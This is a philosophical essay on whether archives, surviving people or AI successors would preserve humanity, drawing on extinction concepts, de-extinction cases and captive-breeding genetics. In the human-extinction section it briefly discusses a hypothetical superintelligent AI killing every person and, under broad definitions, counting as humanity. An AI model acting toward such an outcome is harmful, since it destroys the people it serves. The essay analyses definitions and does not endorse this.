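# Is storing humanity's records the same as preserving humanity?

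## The question and the ideas it draws on

Some people build archives meant to outlast civilization. Others expect AI systems trained on human writing to carry on after humans are gone. Both groups speak of preserving humanity, but the phrase can mean several different things, so it is not obvious that either would do it.

Suppose a library on the Moon holds every book, film, song, dataset and human genome ever stored, and no people are left anywhere. Now suppose instead that a few thousand people are alive on Earth, and every library, server and archive is gone. Which of these worlds has preserved humanity, and in what sense?

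Both worlds have counterparts in real projects. Arch Mission Foundation's *The Billion Year Archive* says its scheme, which includes a 30-million-page archive that crash-landed on the Moon in 2019, has the potential to guarantee that "our species and civilization will never be lost". The Apkallu Initiative, proposed on the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams in 2018, starts from the opposite assumption, that small communities survive a global cataclysm as hunter-gatherers but their cities, farms and libraries are destroyed. The project is meant to help them start civilization again.

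Most people would probably choose the living population. That seems right, but it depends on how many survivors there are and what they can do. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, able to feed themselves and have children but not to rebuild the population. She thinks humanity is over in this case, even though humans still exist. A few thousand people who could grow into millions are much better placed to continue humanity.

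The library also has some appeal. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Rethinking the Value of Humanity* considers the idea that humanity's value lies in its accomplishments, such as its knowledge and art. On that view, if invading aliens were about to end the human race, an assurance that they would keep the best of those accomplishments might console us somewhat. The case for the Moon library is weaker, though, because the aliens would be there to look after the works and perhaps enjoy them, while nobody may ever visit the library.

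### Records, living practices and captive species

A record is a stored trace of people or their culture, such as a text, a recording, a genome or a model file (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). It does nothing until someone or something uses it. A living practice is an activity that people carry on, teach, correct and change. For example, a printed hymn is a record, while a congregation's singing of it every Sunday is a living practice.

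The Moon library contains records and no living practice. The survivors on Earth have lost the hymn book, but they still talk, sing, cook, raise children and argue about fairness, and the older ones show the younger ones how. Much of what they know may never have been in the books. *Doomsday*, a Scientific American blog post, described even science, medicine and engineering as partly oral traditions.

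Finneron-Burns also discusses a case from Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017), in which each human generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. Frick says that the species survives but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". The survivors without a library differ from these generations mainly in that they learn from elders and remember those who came before. If Frick is right, that difference matters a good deal, even though neither group has any records.

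Conservation biologists have terms for a similar problem. In situ conservation protects a species in the habitat where it lives. Ex situ conservation keeps it outside that habitat, as living animals or plants, seeds, or frozen cells. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014) defines individuals as ex situ when people confine them to a smaller area than they or their offspring would naturally use, remove them from many of their ecological processes, and manage them to some degree. There is a gradient between the two conditions. For example, a wild herd that rangers guard from poachers and feed in winter is partly managed by people, as a zoo herd is.

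Under the IUCN (2001) Red List criteria, a species is Extinct when there is no reasonable doubt that its last individual has died. It is Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in captivity, in cultivation or as a naturalized population well outside its past range. Biologists therefore have a name for a species that still exists but has lost something important, while there is no agreed equivalent for humanity.

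Conservationists disagree about how much a captive population is worth. In its guidelines, the IUCN treats ex situ work as a complement to field conservation and cautions that it is not promoting such work over other measures. *Bring the captive closer to the wild* (2021) argues that ex situ work should have a larger role because rising extinction rates and climate change make it unwise to rely heavily on field conservation.

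### Three arguments

Three claims about humanity's survival are easy to run together:

- The record argument: what matters about humanity survives if its records do, whether or not anyone uses them.
- The backup argument: records preserve humanity because someone could later rebuild people and culture from them.
- The heir argument: AI systems formed from human culture would carry on what matters about humanity.

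The last of these often comes up in discussions of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes successionism from the hope that humans will become something else by merging with machines or uploading their minds, a hope Torres finds common in Silicon Valley.

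The three arguments are independent. Someone can accept the record argument and still think rebuilding is hopeless, because by that argument the Moon library is already enough. Someone who accepts only the backup argument will see little point in an archive that nobody ever opens. The technology writer Kevin Kelly seems close to this position in *The Forever Book*. He wants to compress civilization into a small library that works as a seed, and says that nobody has such a seed until it has produced a second generation.

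The heir argument does not depend on the other two. A person could believe that unread archives are worthless and that nobody will ever bring human beings back, and still think that AI systems which inquire, make things and care about one another would carry on what matters. A person could also accept the backup argument and reject the heir argument. Finneron-Burns ends by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". That definition excludes AI systems, however accomplished, but seems to include people grown from stored genomes and taught from stored books.

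The heir argument does not amount to successionism either. One can believe that AI would carry on what matters and still think it monstrous to let everyone die for its sake. One can also favor succession without relying on the heir argument. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argued that humans should engineer their own extinction because artificial minds would, by hypothesis, live much better lives. That reason would apply just as well to minds that had inherited nothing from us.

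Keeping the arguments apart is useful because different evidence counts against each. Kelly concedes that engineers cannot set up a chip factory from blueprints alone and need experienced people present. This is a serious problem for the backup argument but not for the record argument, which does not depend on anybody building anything. Evidence that AI systems have no conscious experience would count against many versions of the heir argument but would not affect the other two arguments.

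Advocates sometimes make more than one argument. The Arch Mission Foundation calls its lunar archive a "backup of civilization", which suggests that someone will restore something from it. The foundation also promises that its wider archive will remain whatever happens on Earth. That promise could hold for a billion years even if no one ever restored anything from the archive.

### Four meanings of "preserving humanity"

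"Preserving humanity" can mean keeping information. The Moon library does this about as well as anything could, and the survivors on Earth do it badly. Whether information has survived is a factual matter that depends on whether the medium is intact and legible.

Preserving humanity can mean keeping the species, *Homo sapiens*, alive. Survivors would preserve humanity in this sense, but a library would not, unless a stored genome counts as a member of the species. Some philosophers doubt that humanity should be defined by species. Finneron-Burns quotes Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord, who would extend the word to any new kind of moral agent that humans create. Under these definitions, humanity could continue after *Homo sapiens* died out.

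Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, traces part of the disagreement to an older one about what each of us is. According to animalism, you are a living human organism, so no non-biological AI system could be one of us. According to the psychological approach, you are a mind, which persists through things like continuing memories, plans and character. If minds of the relevant kind can run on non-biological hardware, then some AI systems might count as "us", and we would not necessarily be extinct in a future that contained only those systems. Sauchelli doubts that any current system qualifies, mainly out of doubt that digital systems can have the right sort of consciousness.

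A third thing people may want to keep is culture in practice, with someone still speaking the languages and doing the mathematics. The survivors keep part of this, and how much depends on who is among them. The species can live on without it, as in Finneron-Burns's example of a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason and so ends complex language, art and science. She suspects that many people would insist that humanity survives only if the things that make humans unique, such as intelligence and culture, survive too. In the reverse case, culture would continue without humans. Whether AI systems could practise it is one of the main points the heir argument depends on.

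Finally, preserving humanity can mean keeping whatever gives the information, the species and the culture their value. This aim differs from the others because we cannot tell whether it has succeeded without first deciding what that value is. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that extinction would involve billions of deaths, but billions of people will die in any case. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will survive them, and philosophers give competing explanations of why that matters.

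One explanation of why preserving humanity matters is the number of flourishing lives the future could hold. On this view, an archive that never leads to any lives is worth nothing, however complete it is. The view also implies that a few thousand survivors would matter mostly because of their descendants, and that AI systems with good lives might be as valuable as people, or more so.

Another explanation treats humanity as an existing thing of value that should be conserved. Frick defends a view of this kind, holding that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to try to sustain it. The valuable features he singles out, as Finneron-Burns quotes him, are capacities such as rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history and the ability to produce and appreciate art. A library contains what people made by using these capacities,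 but it cannot appreciate anything itself, so Frick's view supports the record argument less than one might expect from a theory about conserving valuable things.

The implications of Frick's list for AI are less clear, because a machine might one day have every capacity on it. Finneron-Burns resists the conclusion that such machines would be humanity, drawing on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It may matter to us that humans are the ones who think and create. Sauchelli replies that this is not yet a reason, because someone who appeals to kinship has to explain why it should carry so much weight. The reply has force, but defenders of other final values face a similar demand and do not obviously meet it any better.

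### What a comparison with conservation can do

Advocates of archives compare them to seed banks. In The Technium's *The Library of Utility*, Kelly imagines a mountain library of practical knowledge and calls it "the cultural equivalent of the Svalbard seed bank", the Arctic vault that holds frozen seeds of crop plants. What would have to be true for the comparison to hold?

A seed is alive. The IUCN guidelines apply to live entities, including seeds, gametes (eggs and sperm), living cell lines and whole organisms. They do not list books or genome sequences in databases. A viable seed in suitable soil starts to grow by itself, but a book needs a reader who already knows the language. Kelly sees part of the difficulty, granting that an acorn needs soil and a forest and that a whale embryo needs a mother. The word "seed" makes it easy to skip the premise about what plays the mother's part for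 a civilization.

Ex situ conservation also requires keepers. IUCN's definition includes human management, and somebody has to feed the animals and repair the freezers. The Moon library in the opening example has no keeper because humans have died out. AI systems could perhaps maintain it, but then much of the case for archives would rest on claims about AI.

Unstated premises of this kind seem to be common in arguments about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises and 39.7% of their definitions unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual claims. The sample is a single podcast, so the exact figures shouldn't be expected to hold for debates about archives. Still, "preserve" and "humanity" are the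 sort of words whose definitions people take for granted.

Conservation also supplies tested cases, because biologists have taken many species into captivity and recorded the results. Archives can't be tested against human extinction in this way. *IUCN ex situ management guidelines* (McGowan et al., 2017) cites an analysis of 68 vertebrate species whose conservation status had improved, in which captive breeding was a major factor for 16. This is decent evidence that keeping a species outside its habitat can help to save it. But it concerns living animals in human care, so it supports the backup argument only to the extent that stored records resemble a captive breeding population.

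Comparing humanity with an endangered species cannot settle what is valuable. Two biologists may agree about the size, genetics and behaviour of a captive population and still disagree about whether the species has been saved, because one cares about its place in an ecosystem and the other cares that it exists. More facts about the animals will not resolve this. The human case is further complicated because many people care whether humanity continues, whereas an oryx presumably has no opinion about the future of its species. A theory of what humanity's survival is worth has to include how much people's views on it count.

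## When a species counts as extinct

The Red List counts a species as extinct when its last individual has died. This test works well for the dodo, but less well for the few species that have no living members but whose cells, frozen in laboratories, would grow if thawed.

### Three senses of "extinct"

One of the fullest philosophical treatments of the problem comes from Delord (2007), in *The nature of extinction*. Finkelman, in *On the Death of Species*, summarizes the three senses of the word that Delord distinguishes:

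- A species is functionally extinct if it no longer contributes to ecosystem processes.
- It is demographically extinct if it has no living members.
- It is finally extinct if the information needed to propagate it has vanished.

This report uses "functionally extinct" in Delord's sense. Other writers use it differently. For example, *extinction*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, applies the term to populations that have become too small to matter.

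If all that remains of a species of wild goat is a few vials of skin cells in liquid nitrogen, the species is functionally extinct, because no goats are left to graze or feed wolves. It does not seem to be finally extinct, because the cells contain its genome. Whether it is demographically extinct depends on whether a cell can be a member of a species. Most people would probably say a skin cell can't be, but they might hesitate over a frozen embryo or a dormant seed.

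It is also unclear whether the goat has escaped final extinction. A skin cell can't become a goat without an egg and a womb, which would have to come from another species. Some traits also depend on upbringing. Novak (2018), in *De-Extinction*, gives the example of the passenger pigeon, which lived in enormous flocks. Geneticists might find the mutation behind this sociability, put it into another pigeon and see no effect unless the bird grew up in a colony. Novak adds that for many extinct species, nobody recorded the conditions their traits depended on. So a species' genome could survive intact even though some of the information needed to propagate the species has been lost.

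Finkelman prefers a single definition, under which a species is extinct if and only if the probability of any observer's encountering it approaches zero. He builds on biologists' common practice of estimating when a species died out by extrapolating from recorded sightings. Delord's three senses then mark different levels of significance as the probability approaches zero. The definition's advantages are that it uses one concept throughout and can accommodate new technology. But if the observers are actual people, cutting the cloning budget makes the frozen goat more extinct, and a healthy population on an island that nobody will ever visit is already extinct. The definition seems to describe our evidence about a species better than the condition of the species itself. It is also awkward to apply to humans, who would be both the observers and the species observed.

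### Kinds and individuals

Whether an extinct species could return depends partly on what a species is. One view is that a species is a kind, which organisms belong to because of the traits they share. The standard example of a kind is gold. Anything with atomic number 79 is gold, wherever it came from. If all the gold in the universe disappeared and a star later made more, there would be gold again. Delord treats species as classes in roughly this way. He denies any simple analogy between extinction and death, and argues that genetic technology turns species into "interactive kinds, which can go extinct and be recreated".

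The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued in the 1970s that a species is a historical individual, more like a family than like gold. Odenbaugh, Slater and Lean (2023) explain in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* that a species, on this view, begins and ends at particular times, lives in particular places, and consists of organisms that interact and reproduce with one another. A stranger who looks exactly like your grandfather is not your grandfather, and an animal that looks exactly like a dodo is likewise not a dodo unless it descends from dodos. Because membership depends on descent, the view implies that a species can't come back once its lineage has ended.

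The main difficulty for the kind view is choosing which traits define a species. If the list is short, other animals can fit it. Lynch's *Colossal Disinformation* retells the story in which Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds and Diogenes presented him with a plucked chicken. A long list excludes some humans, because people differ from one another by about six million mutations, by Lynch's count. A defender could require only close overall resemblance, but unrelated organisms sometimes evolve similar traits, and biologists do not normally classify them as one species for that reason.

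The historical view has trouble with gaps in a lineage. Odenbaugh and colleagues describe how researchers grew fertile narrow-leafed campions, which are small flowering plants, from fruit tissue that had lain in Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. If the campion had died out everywhere else in the meantime, it would be odd to call the new plants a new species. A defender of the historical view can say that the lineage had only paused, which seems right, but then has to explain which pauses a lineage can survive.

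Odenbaugh and colleagues argue that cloning or genetic engineering could causally connect new mammoths to the last ones on Wrangel Island, which died about 4,000 years ago. They compare this to in vitro fertilization, which produces a human baby even though a laboratory is involved. The comparison seems too quick, because in IVF living cells from the parents connect one generation to the next, while a mammoth built from DNA sequences would be connected to earlier mammoths through a data file.

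Davinack and Daniels (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*. They regard a frozen embryo as a stage of the lineage itself, and an animal cloned from a preserved cell as directly connected to the old population. But they would regard a population built from synthesized genomes as newly assembled from information, however accurate the sequences were. Their view matches what most people would say about IVF, and it allows the campion to count as a continuation of its species. It is less clear why a causal chain must run through cells rather than a computer to preserve a species. This matters for humanity because our archives hold mostly data.

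### The ibex and the dire wolf

The Pyrenean ibex, or bucardo, was a subspecies of wild goat that hunters had reduced to fewer than a hundred animals by 1900. *Endlings*, a book about the last members of species, reports that a 1995 survey of its last refuge found three, all female. In April 1999 a team trapped the last one, known as Celia, and took a clipping from her ear. A falling tree killed her the following January.

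Folch and colleagues (2009), in *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies*, report that they thawed Celia's skin cells and fused them with domestic goat eggs from which they had removed the nuclei. A news item carried by the Center for Genetics and Society lists 782 eggs and 407 embryos. Qureshi, in *Reversing extinction*, says that the team transferred 208 embryos to surrogate mothers. (Lynch's total of 439 embryos doesn't match these figures, but nobody disputes the outcome.) Folch and colleagues report that seven of 57 surrogates became pregnant and one carried to term. On 30 July 2003, she gave birth by caesarean to a female whose nuclear DNA matched Celia's. The kid died of lung defects within minutes.

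The clone was a bucardo on the kind view if the relevant traits are genetic, and on the historical view if a line of descent can run through a frozen skin cell. Some scientists object that such a clone carries another species' mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy and have their own DNA. Novak replies that all the brown bears on three Alaskan islands have polar bear mitochondria and are still brown bears. *Endlings* argues that even a new clone "will never be a bucardo" because the moment has gone. But if human intervention and a changed world are enough to disqualify an animal, it is hard to see why California condors bred in captivity and released should still count as condors, as conservationists think they do.

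The claim that the bucardo as a whole came back in 2003 is much less plausible. Lynch notes that even a healthy clone would have had no male to breed with. In Delord's terms, the bucardo remained functionally extinct throughout but stopped being demographically extinct for a few minutes. Whether it is finally extinct depends on what "propagate" means. Celia's cells might yield any number of copies of her, but they contain no Y chromosome, so they can't supply the males an ordinary breeding population needs.

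The dire wolf case differs because nobody had living cells to start from. The species died out more than 10,000 years ago, and Davinack and Daniels estimate that it split from the ancestors of living wolves about 5.7 million years ago. On 7 April 2025, Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, announced that it had re-created the species. Its scientists had compared ancient dire wolf DNA with the genomes of living relatives, made 20 edits across 14 genes in grey wolf cells, and cloned animals from the edited cells. According to Lynch, 15 of the edits copied dire wolf variants. The scientists produced the pale coats by disabling two pigment genes, a change known to be safe in grey wolves, because the dire wolf's own pigment variants might have caused deafness or blindness.

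Colossal has described the animals in several ways. Davinack and Daniels cite its public claims of a successful revival, while the company's *IUCN SSC Alignment*, a document about conservation guidelines, calls them "our proxy dire wolves". Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reports that Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, clarified that they are grey wolves. She had earlier defended the name "dire wolf" by appealing to a concept of species based on appearance.

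The IUCN Canid Specialist Group responded with *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), which credited the company with a significant breakthrough in isolating the cells it used. But the group would not call the animals dire wolves, or even proxies for them. According to the statement, as quoted in The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*, there was no evidence that the animals were physically distinct from grey wolves and resembled dire wolves. The specialists added that knowledge of the dire wolf's behaviour and ecology is inherently limited because the animal is extinct.

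On the historical view, the animals are grey wolves because they descend from grey wolves. The kind view could favour the company only if a few visible traits were enough to make an animal a dire wolf, and the specialists doubt that the animals have even those. The claim of revival therefore fails on both views. The argument has continued into 2026. Davinack and Daniels, writing in November, call the underlying mistake "lineage–genome conflation", which means treating the reconstruction of some genetic features as the recovery of a lineage. Colossal has meanwhile added the bluebuck, an extinct antelope, to the list of species it hopes to bring back.

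### Evolutionary torpor

Novak, who works for the de-extinction organization Revive & Restore, agrees that editing a living relative produces only a stand-in for the lost species. He thinks frozen cells are different. Every organism passes through a single-cell stage, and clinicians and breeders have frozen fertilized eggs, implanted them months or years later and obtained healthy young. Novak says that if all the adults of a species died while fertilized eggs remained in storage, we should regard those eggs as potential individuals. He applies the same reasoning to other types of cell because cloning can produce an animal from them. He therefore describes the bucardo population as zero many-celled individuals and several million single-celled ones.

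Novak calls a species "evolutionarily torpid" when its members have stopped reproducing without help, and so it has stopped evolving, but living material remains from which someone could restart it. He reserves "globally extinct" for species with no living members and no remaining reproductive material of any kind. Under his definitions, the northern white rhinoceros, with two surviving females and a stock of frozen cells, is torpid, and the woolly mammoth is extinct, even though scientists have sequenced its genome.

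The proposal is reasonable for embryos, which are already young organisms of their species, but weaker for skin cells. A skin cell will not develop into an animal unless a technician moves its nucleus into an egg. If that possibility were enough to make the cell an individual, a single living ibex would count as billions of individuals. A more modest claim is that the cells are remains from which biologists might produce an individual. The bucardo would then be demographically extinct but perhaps recoverable, which Delord's terms already allow us to say.

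Another worry is that nobody could ever declare a species extinct under a rule like Novak's. Odenbaugh and colleagues answer that scientists cannot extract information from DNA older than about 1.5 million years, so species that disappeared earlier than that could at least be declared extinct. This is true, but it doesn't help conservationists much, because they mostly deal with species that disappeared in the last few centuries.

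In 2026, the historian Sadiah Qureshi published a criticism of the idea that focused mainly on its effects. She asks why anyone would pay to protect living animals if frozen tissue relieves our guilt about a vanished one. Longreads quotes her as saying that this way of thinking turns extinction into "a temporary inconvenience we can choose to address later". Some evidence supports her worry. Lynch reports that after the dire wolf announcement, the US Secretary of the Interior, Doug Burgum, wrote that de-extinction technology could help create a future in which "populations are never at risk", and complained that species never leave the endangered list.

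Novak may still have classified the bucardo correctly, since a true description can have bad effects. One politician's post is also weak evidence of how conservation budgets will change. But Novak recommends his categories partly because he thinks they help conservation more than a binary choice between extinct and surviving, so their effects are a fair test of that claim. Qureshi also asks what distinguishes being alive from existing as dormant genetic material, which is a more direct challenge. Novak's account of single-celled individuals does not fully answer it.

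### Human extinction

In the human case, people also disagree about which beings the word "humanity" covers. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes a narrow definition, which includes only *Homo sapiens*, from broad definitions that also include successors. For example, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", including non-biological ones.

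Torres points out that if humanity means Earth-originating intelligent life, as Bostrom defines it, then an AI that killed every person on Earth would itself count as humanity, and no human extinction would have occurred. On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, this would follow only if the AI had comparable moral status and counted as our descendant. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one of them hopes to see *Homo sapiens* replaced.

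Delord's demographic sense is the easiest to apply to humans. On the narrow definition, humanity is demographically extinct when the last person dies. Humanity is therefore not extinct while the few thousand survivors imagined in the previous section are alive, but it may be in danger of extinction, since the estimates of the minimum viable human population that Torres cites range from 150 to 40,000. On a broad definition, humanity could continue after they all died if the right sort of AI systems existed.

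Definitions of extinction differ on whether it must be permanent. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, says that most people take it to mean that our species disappears "entirely and forever". The article on superintelligence uses a minimal definition that requires only that humans exist at one time and not at some later time. If everyone died and machines grew new people from stored embryos a thousand years later, humanity would have gone extinct and come back on the minimal definition, but would never have gone extinct on the ordinary one. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only as long as new trees replace the old. If loggers clear a forest and someone replants it a century later with seed collected there, people will disagree about whether it is the same forest, though they may agree on every fact about the trees.

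The functional sense needs adjusting, because few people who fear human extinction worry about our contribution to ecosystems. The closest equivalent is probably the part people play in culture by making things, reasoning and teaching one another. Humanity could become functionally extinct in this sense while billions of people were still alive, as in Finneron-Burns's example of the virus that destroys the ability to reason.

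Final extinction, in Delord's sense, would require the loss of whatever information is needed to produce more humans. This is the sense closest to the record argument, which seems to be that humanity is not gone until its information is gone. But the record argument is supposed to hold whether or not anyone uses the records, and an archive of symphonies and court judgments would not prevent final extinction unless it helped somebody to produce people. The record argument therefore needs a sense of extinction that leaves out propagation, and a separate reason to think that no other sort of extinction matters. Novak, who counts the mammoth as extinct even though its genome has been sequenced, does not support the argument.

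The backup argument fits Delord's scheme better. Its premise is that humanity might become demographically extinct, but that this would be reversible as long as final extinction had not occurred. If humanity is a kind, people built from genome files and taught from books could be as human as we are. If it is a historical individual, then by Davinack and Daniels's standard, stored embryos would continue the human lineage, but people assembled from sequence data would be a new population that resembled us. Someone who makes the backup argument and takes the historical view should therefore care more about storing embryos than about storing records.

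Novak's category gives an odd result for humans. If everyone died tomorrow, *Homo sapiens* would be evolutionarily torpid, not extinct, until the tanks in the world's fertility clinics warmed up. Yet human embryos would have no surrogate mothers, unlike the bucardo embryos, which goats and ibex could carry.

The heir argument is compatible with both the demographic extinction of *Homo sapiens* and the loss of any means of producing more of us. It requires humanity's functions, in the extended sense, to continue in AI systems. Novak describes one such replacement, in which conservationists released giant tortoises from Aldabra on islands off Mauritius to fill the ecological role of the extinct Mauritian species. The Mauritian species is still extinct, but if its grazing was all that mattered about it, then what mattered has survived. An advocate of the heir argument has to show that humanity's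 functions are likewise all that matters about it, and that AI systems could perform them. Defining "humanity" broadly enough to include AI systems would not show either of these things.

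## What captive breeding and seed banks keep, and what they lose

A species whose last members live in zoos survives as a population, but it changes there. It loses some of the genetic variation its founders carried, and the animals gradually adapt to captivity. The young may also never learn what they would have learned from their elders in the wild. Biologists have measured all of these changes, and some are much easier to prevent or undo than others.

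### The 90% target

Breeding programmes usually aim to keep 90% of the founders' genetic variation for 100 to 200 years, a target that goes back to a 1986 paper by the biologist Michael Soulé and colleagues. To meet it, zoos keep a pedigree, work out which animals have the fewest close relatives in the population, and breed those animals first, moving them between zoos if necessary.

Variation matters partly because inbreeding kills young animals. Frankham (2003), in *Genetics and conservation biology*, cites a study of captive mammals in which inbred young died more often than other young in 41 of 44 populations. On average, mating brothers with sisters cut the survival of their offspring by a third. Variation also matters because a population without it can't evolve when conditions change.

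A standard formula gives the rate of loss:

H_t/H_0 = (1 − 1/(2N_e))^t

H_0 is the population's initial heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population are different. H_t is its heterozygosity after t generations. N_e is the effective population size, the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose variation as fast as the real one does. N_e is usually well below the headcount because some animals never breed and others have many young.

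Together, N_e parents carry 2N_e copies of each gene. If we pick two copies from the next generation, there is one chance in 2N_e that both descend from the same parental copy, in which case they are identical (ignoring new mutations). Heterozygosity therefore falls by a fraction 1/(2N_e) in each generation, and the losses compound, which gives the formula.

Suppose an antelope has a new generation every 5 years. A century is then 20 generations, and keeping 90% of the variation requires an effective population of about 95. Humans have a new generation about every 25 years, so a century is only four generations and an effective population of about 20 is enough. (With N_e = 20, the formula gives 0.975 to the fourth power, or 90.4%.) The human figure is lower because variation is lost with each generation, not each year.

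These are effective sizes, so the headcounts would have to be larger. *Extinct in the wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the species that survive only in human care, cites an average effective size of 26% of the headcount for captive populations of threatened animals. At that ratio, the programme needs about 365 antelope or fewer than 80 people.

Eighty people would therefore meet the usual conservation target for a century, but they would keep very little of a human society. They could speak only a tiny fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. If we chose them at random, there is about a 45% chance that none of them would have a skill found in one person in 100, and a skill found in one person in 10,000 would almost certainly be missing. A planner would choose the members more carefully, but 80 people can learn only a limited number of skills. Many of those skills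 would be lost if the one person who had them died before teaching somebody else.

Heterozygosity is an incomplete measure even of genetic diversity, because a population can lose most of its rare variants while its heterozygosity hardly changes. Twenty founders carry 40 copies of each gene, so there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them carries a variant with a frequency of 1%. Rare variants sometimes matter a great deal, for example when one protects against a new disease.

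The target also has a time limit. An antelope population with an effective size of 95 keeps 90% of its genetic variation after a century but only about 35% after a thousand years. Smith and colleagues say that an isolated population probably needs an effective size of at least 500 to avoid losing diversity, and *Genetics in conservation management* (2014) argues for 1,000. At the average ratio of effective to actual population size, an effective size of 500 means more than 1,900 animals.

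### Adaptation to captivity

Keepers can meet the genetic target and still produce animals that do badly in the wild. Selection continues in captivity, where it favours animals that tolerate crowding, eat the food provided and breed near people. Williams and Hoffman (2009) reviewed the problem in *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs* because most captive breeding programmes are meant to release animals eventually.

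In *Modeling problems in conservation genetics using captive Drosophila populations* (1992), Frankham and Loebel bred wild fruit flies in the laboratory and found that the flies' reproductive success there roughly doubled within eight generations. This shows that animals can adapt to captivity quickly, but it doesn't show how much the adaptation harms them in the wild.

In *Genetic effects of captive breeding cause a rapid, cumulative fitness decline in the wild* (2007), Araki, Cooper and Blouin measured the loss of fitness in steelhead, a form of rainbow trout that migrates to the sea, in Oregon's Hood River. They used DNA from returning fish to match offspring to their parents. They then compared hatchery fish that had two wild parents with hatchery fish that had one wild parent and one from the hatchery. Both groups had grown up in a hatchery, so the difference between them was probably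 genetic and not an effect of upbringing. They estimated that each generation of captive rearing reduced reproductive success in the wild by about 40%.

Christie and colleagues studied the same river in *Genetic adaptation to captivity can occur in a single generation* (2012). When hatchery fish and wild fish both spawned in the hatchery, the hatchery fish produced nearly twice as many offspring that survived to return as adults. This fits Araki's result, since the traits that helped fish in the hatchery seem to have harmed them in the river.

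Some hatcheries have less of this problem than others. Hess and colleagues followed a programme in Idaho that used only wild-born local fish as parents (*Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness of a wild population of Chinook salmon*, 2012). Its hatchery-reared salmon reproduced in the wild about as well as wild salmon. One generation in captivity may therefore do little harm if the parents are always wild. Keepers of a species that is Extinct in the Wild can't use this method because there are no wild parents to take.

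We can't assume the 40% figure holds for every captive species. A steelhead lays thousands of eggs, most of which would die in a river, so a hatchery that keeps many of them alive changes selection drastically. Antelope have one calf at a time, so I expect them to adapt to zoos more slowly, though fewer people have measured this.

The 90% target also conflicts with the aim of avoiding adaptation to captivity. Smith and colleagues note that the risk of adaptation rises with population size and genetic diversity, because selection works best on large, varied populations. Keepers can reduce the conflict by breeding fewer generations in captivity, for instance by storing sperm or embryos for later use.

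### How species in human care have fared

Smith and colleagues counted 95 species (52 animals and 43 plants) that had survived only in human care at some time since 1950. As of 2022, 72 still survived only in human care, 12 had wild populations again and 11 had gone extinct.

Among the species whose fate is known, then, about as many have recovered as have gone extinct. The survey covers only species that had already disappeared from the wild, so this is not a success rate for captive breeding in general. Most of the 12 would presumably have died out without their keepers. The 12 include the European bison, which has recovered enough that the Red List no longer classes it as threatened. The extinct species include the Pinta Island giant tortoise and the St Helena olive.

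Most of the 72 remaining species are in a poor position. Experts recommend starting a captive population with at least 30 to 50 individuals. Eight of the 13 animal species with good records started with fewer than 30, and at least seven of the plant species started with one. Of 30 animal species with population data, half had fewer than 500 individuals and only six had more than 1,500. Six of the plant species grew at a single institution.

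Socorro doves have been bred in captivity for about 37 generations. They descend from 17 birds that a collector took from their Pacific island in 1925, and the species was last seen in the wild in 1972. If the captive doves' effective population had averaged 50, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have lost about 31% of their heterozygosity by now.

Zoos also don't always follow their breeding plans. An analysis cited by Smith and colleagues found that zoos in the main North American breeding programmes carried out 57% of the recommended transfers between institutions and only 20% of the recommended pairings. Some of the reasons are mundane, such as transport and space. Designers of a long-term archive of living material should expect similar problems, and would have to plan for them over much longer periods.

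Conservationists had never tried to return 41 of the surviving species to the wild. Sometimes there is nowhere to return them to. Nobody knows where seven species of *Brugmansia*, a group of South American shrubs, grew in the wild.

The Red List makes these differences hard to see because its assessors look only at wild populations. Père David's deer, with more than 9,000 animals living in varying degrees of wildness across China, was in the same category as species with a few dozen individuals in tanks. Smith and colleagues suggest that one of those species, the Catarina pupfish, might still exist if somebody had assessed and publicized its condition in time.

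In December 2023, after the survey, the IUCN moved the scimitar-horned oryx from Extinct in the Wild to Endangered. Conservationists had been releasing the oryx in Chad since 2016. In 2024, a team released nine sihek, a kingfisher from Guam, on Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific. The release was still a proposal when Smith and colleagues wrote. The team chose an atoll outside the bird's native range because the introduced snakes that wiped out the wild population still live on Guam.

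### What freezing a seed stops

Seed banks avoid most of the problems of captive breeding because frozen seeds don't reproduce. In the formula, t stays at zero while a seed is in the freezer, so the collection loses no heterozygosity as long as its seeds stay alive. Some species' seeds may last for hundreds of years. Smith and colleagues estimated that 31 of 35 plant species that are Extinct in the Wild produce seeds suitable for banking, yet dedicated seed banks reported holding only 11 of 39. This looks like a missed opportunity, since storing seeds costs little compared with keeping animals.

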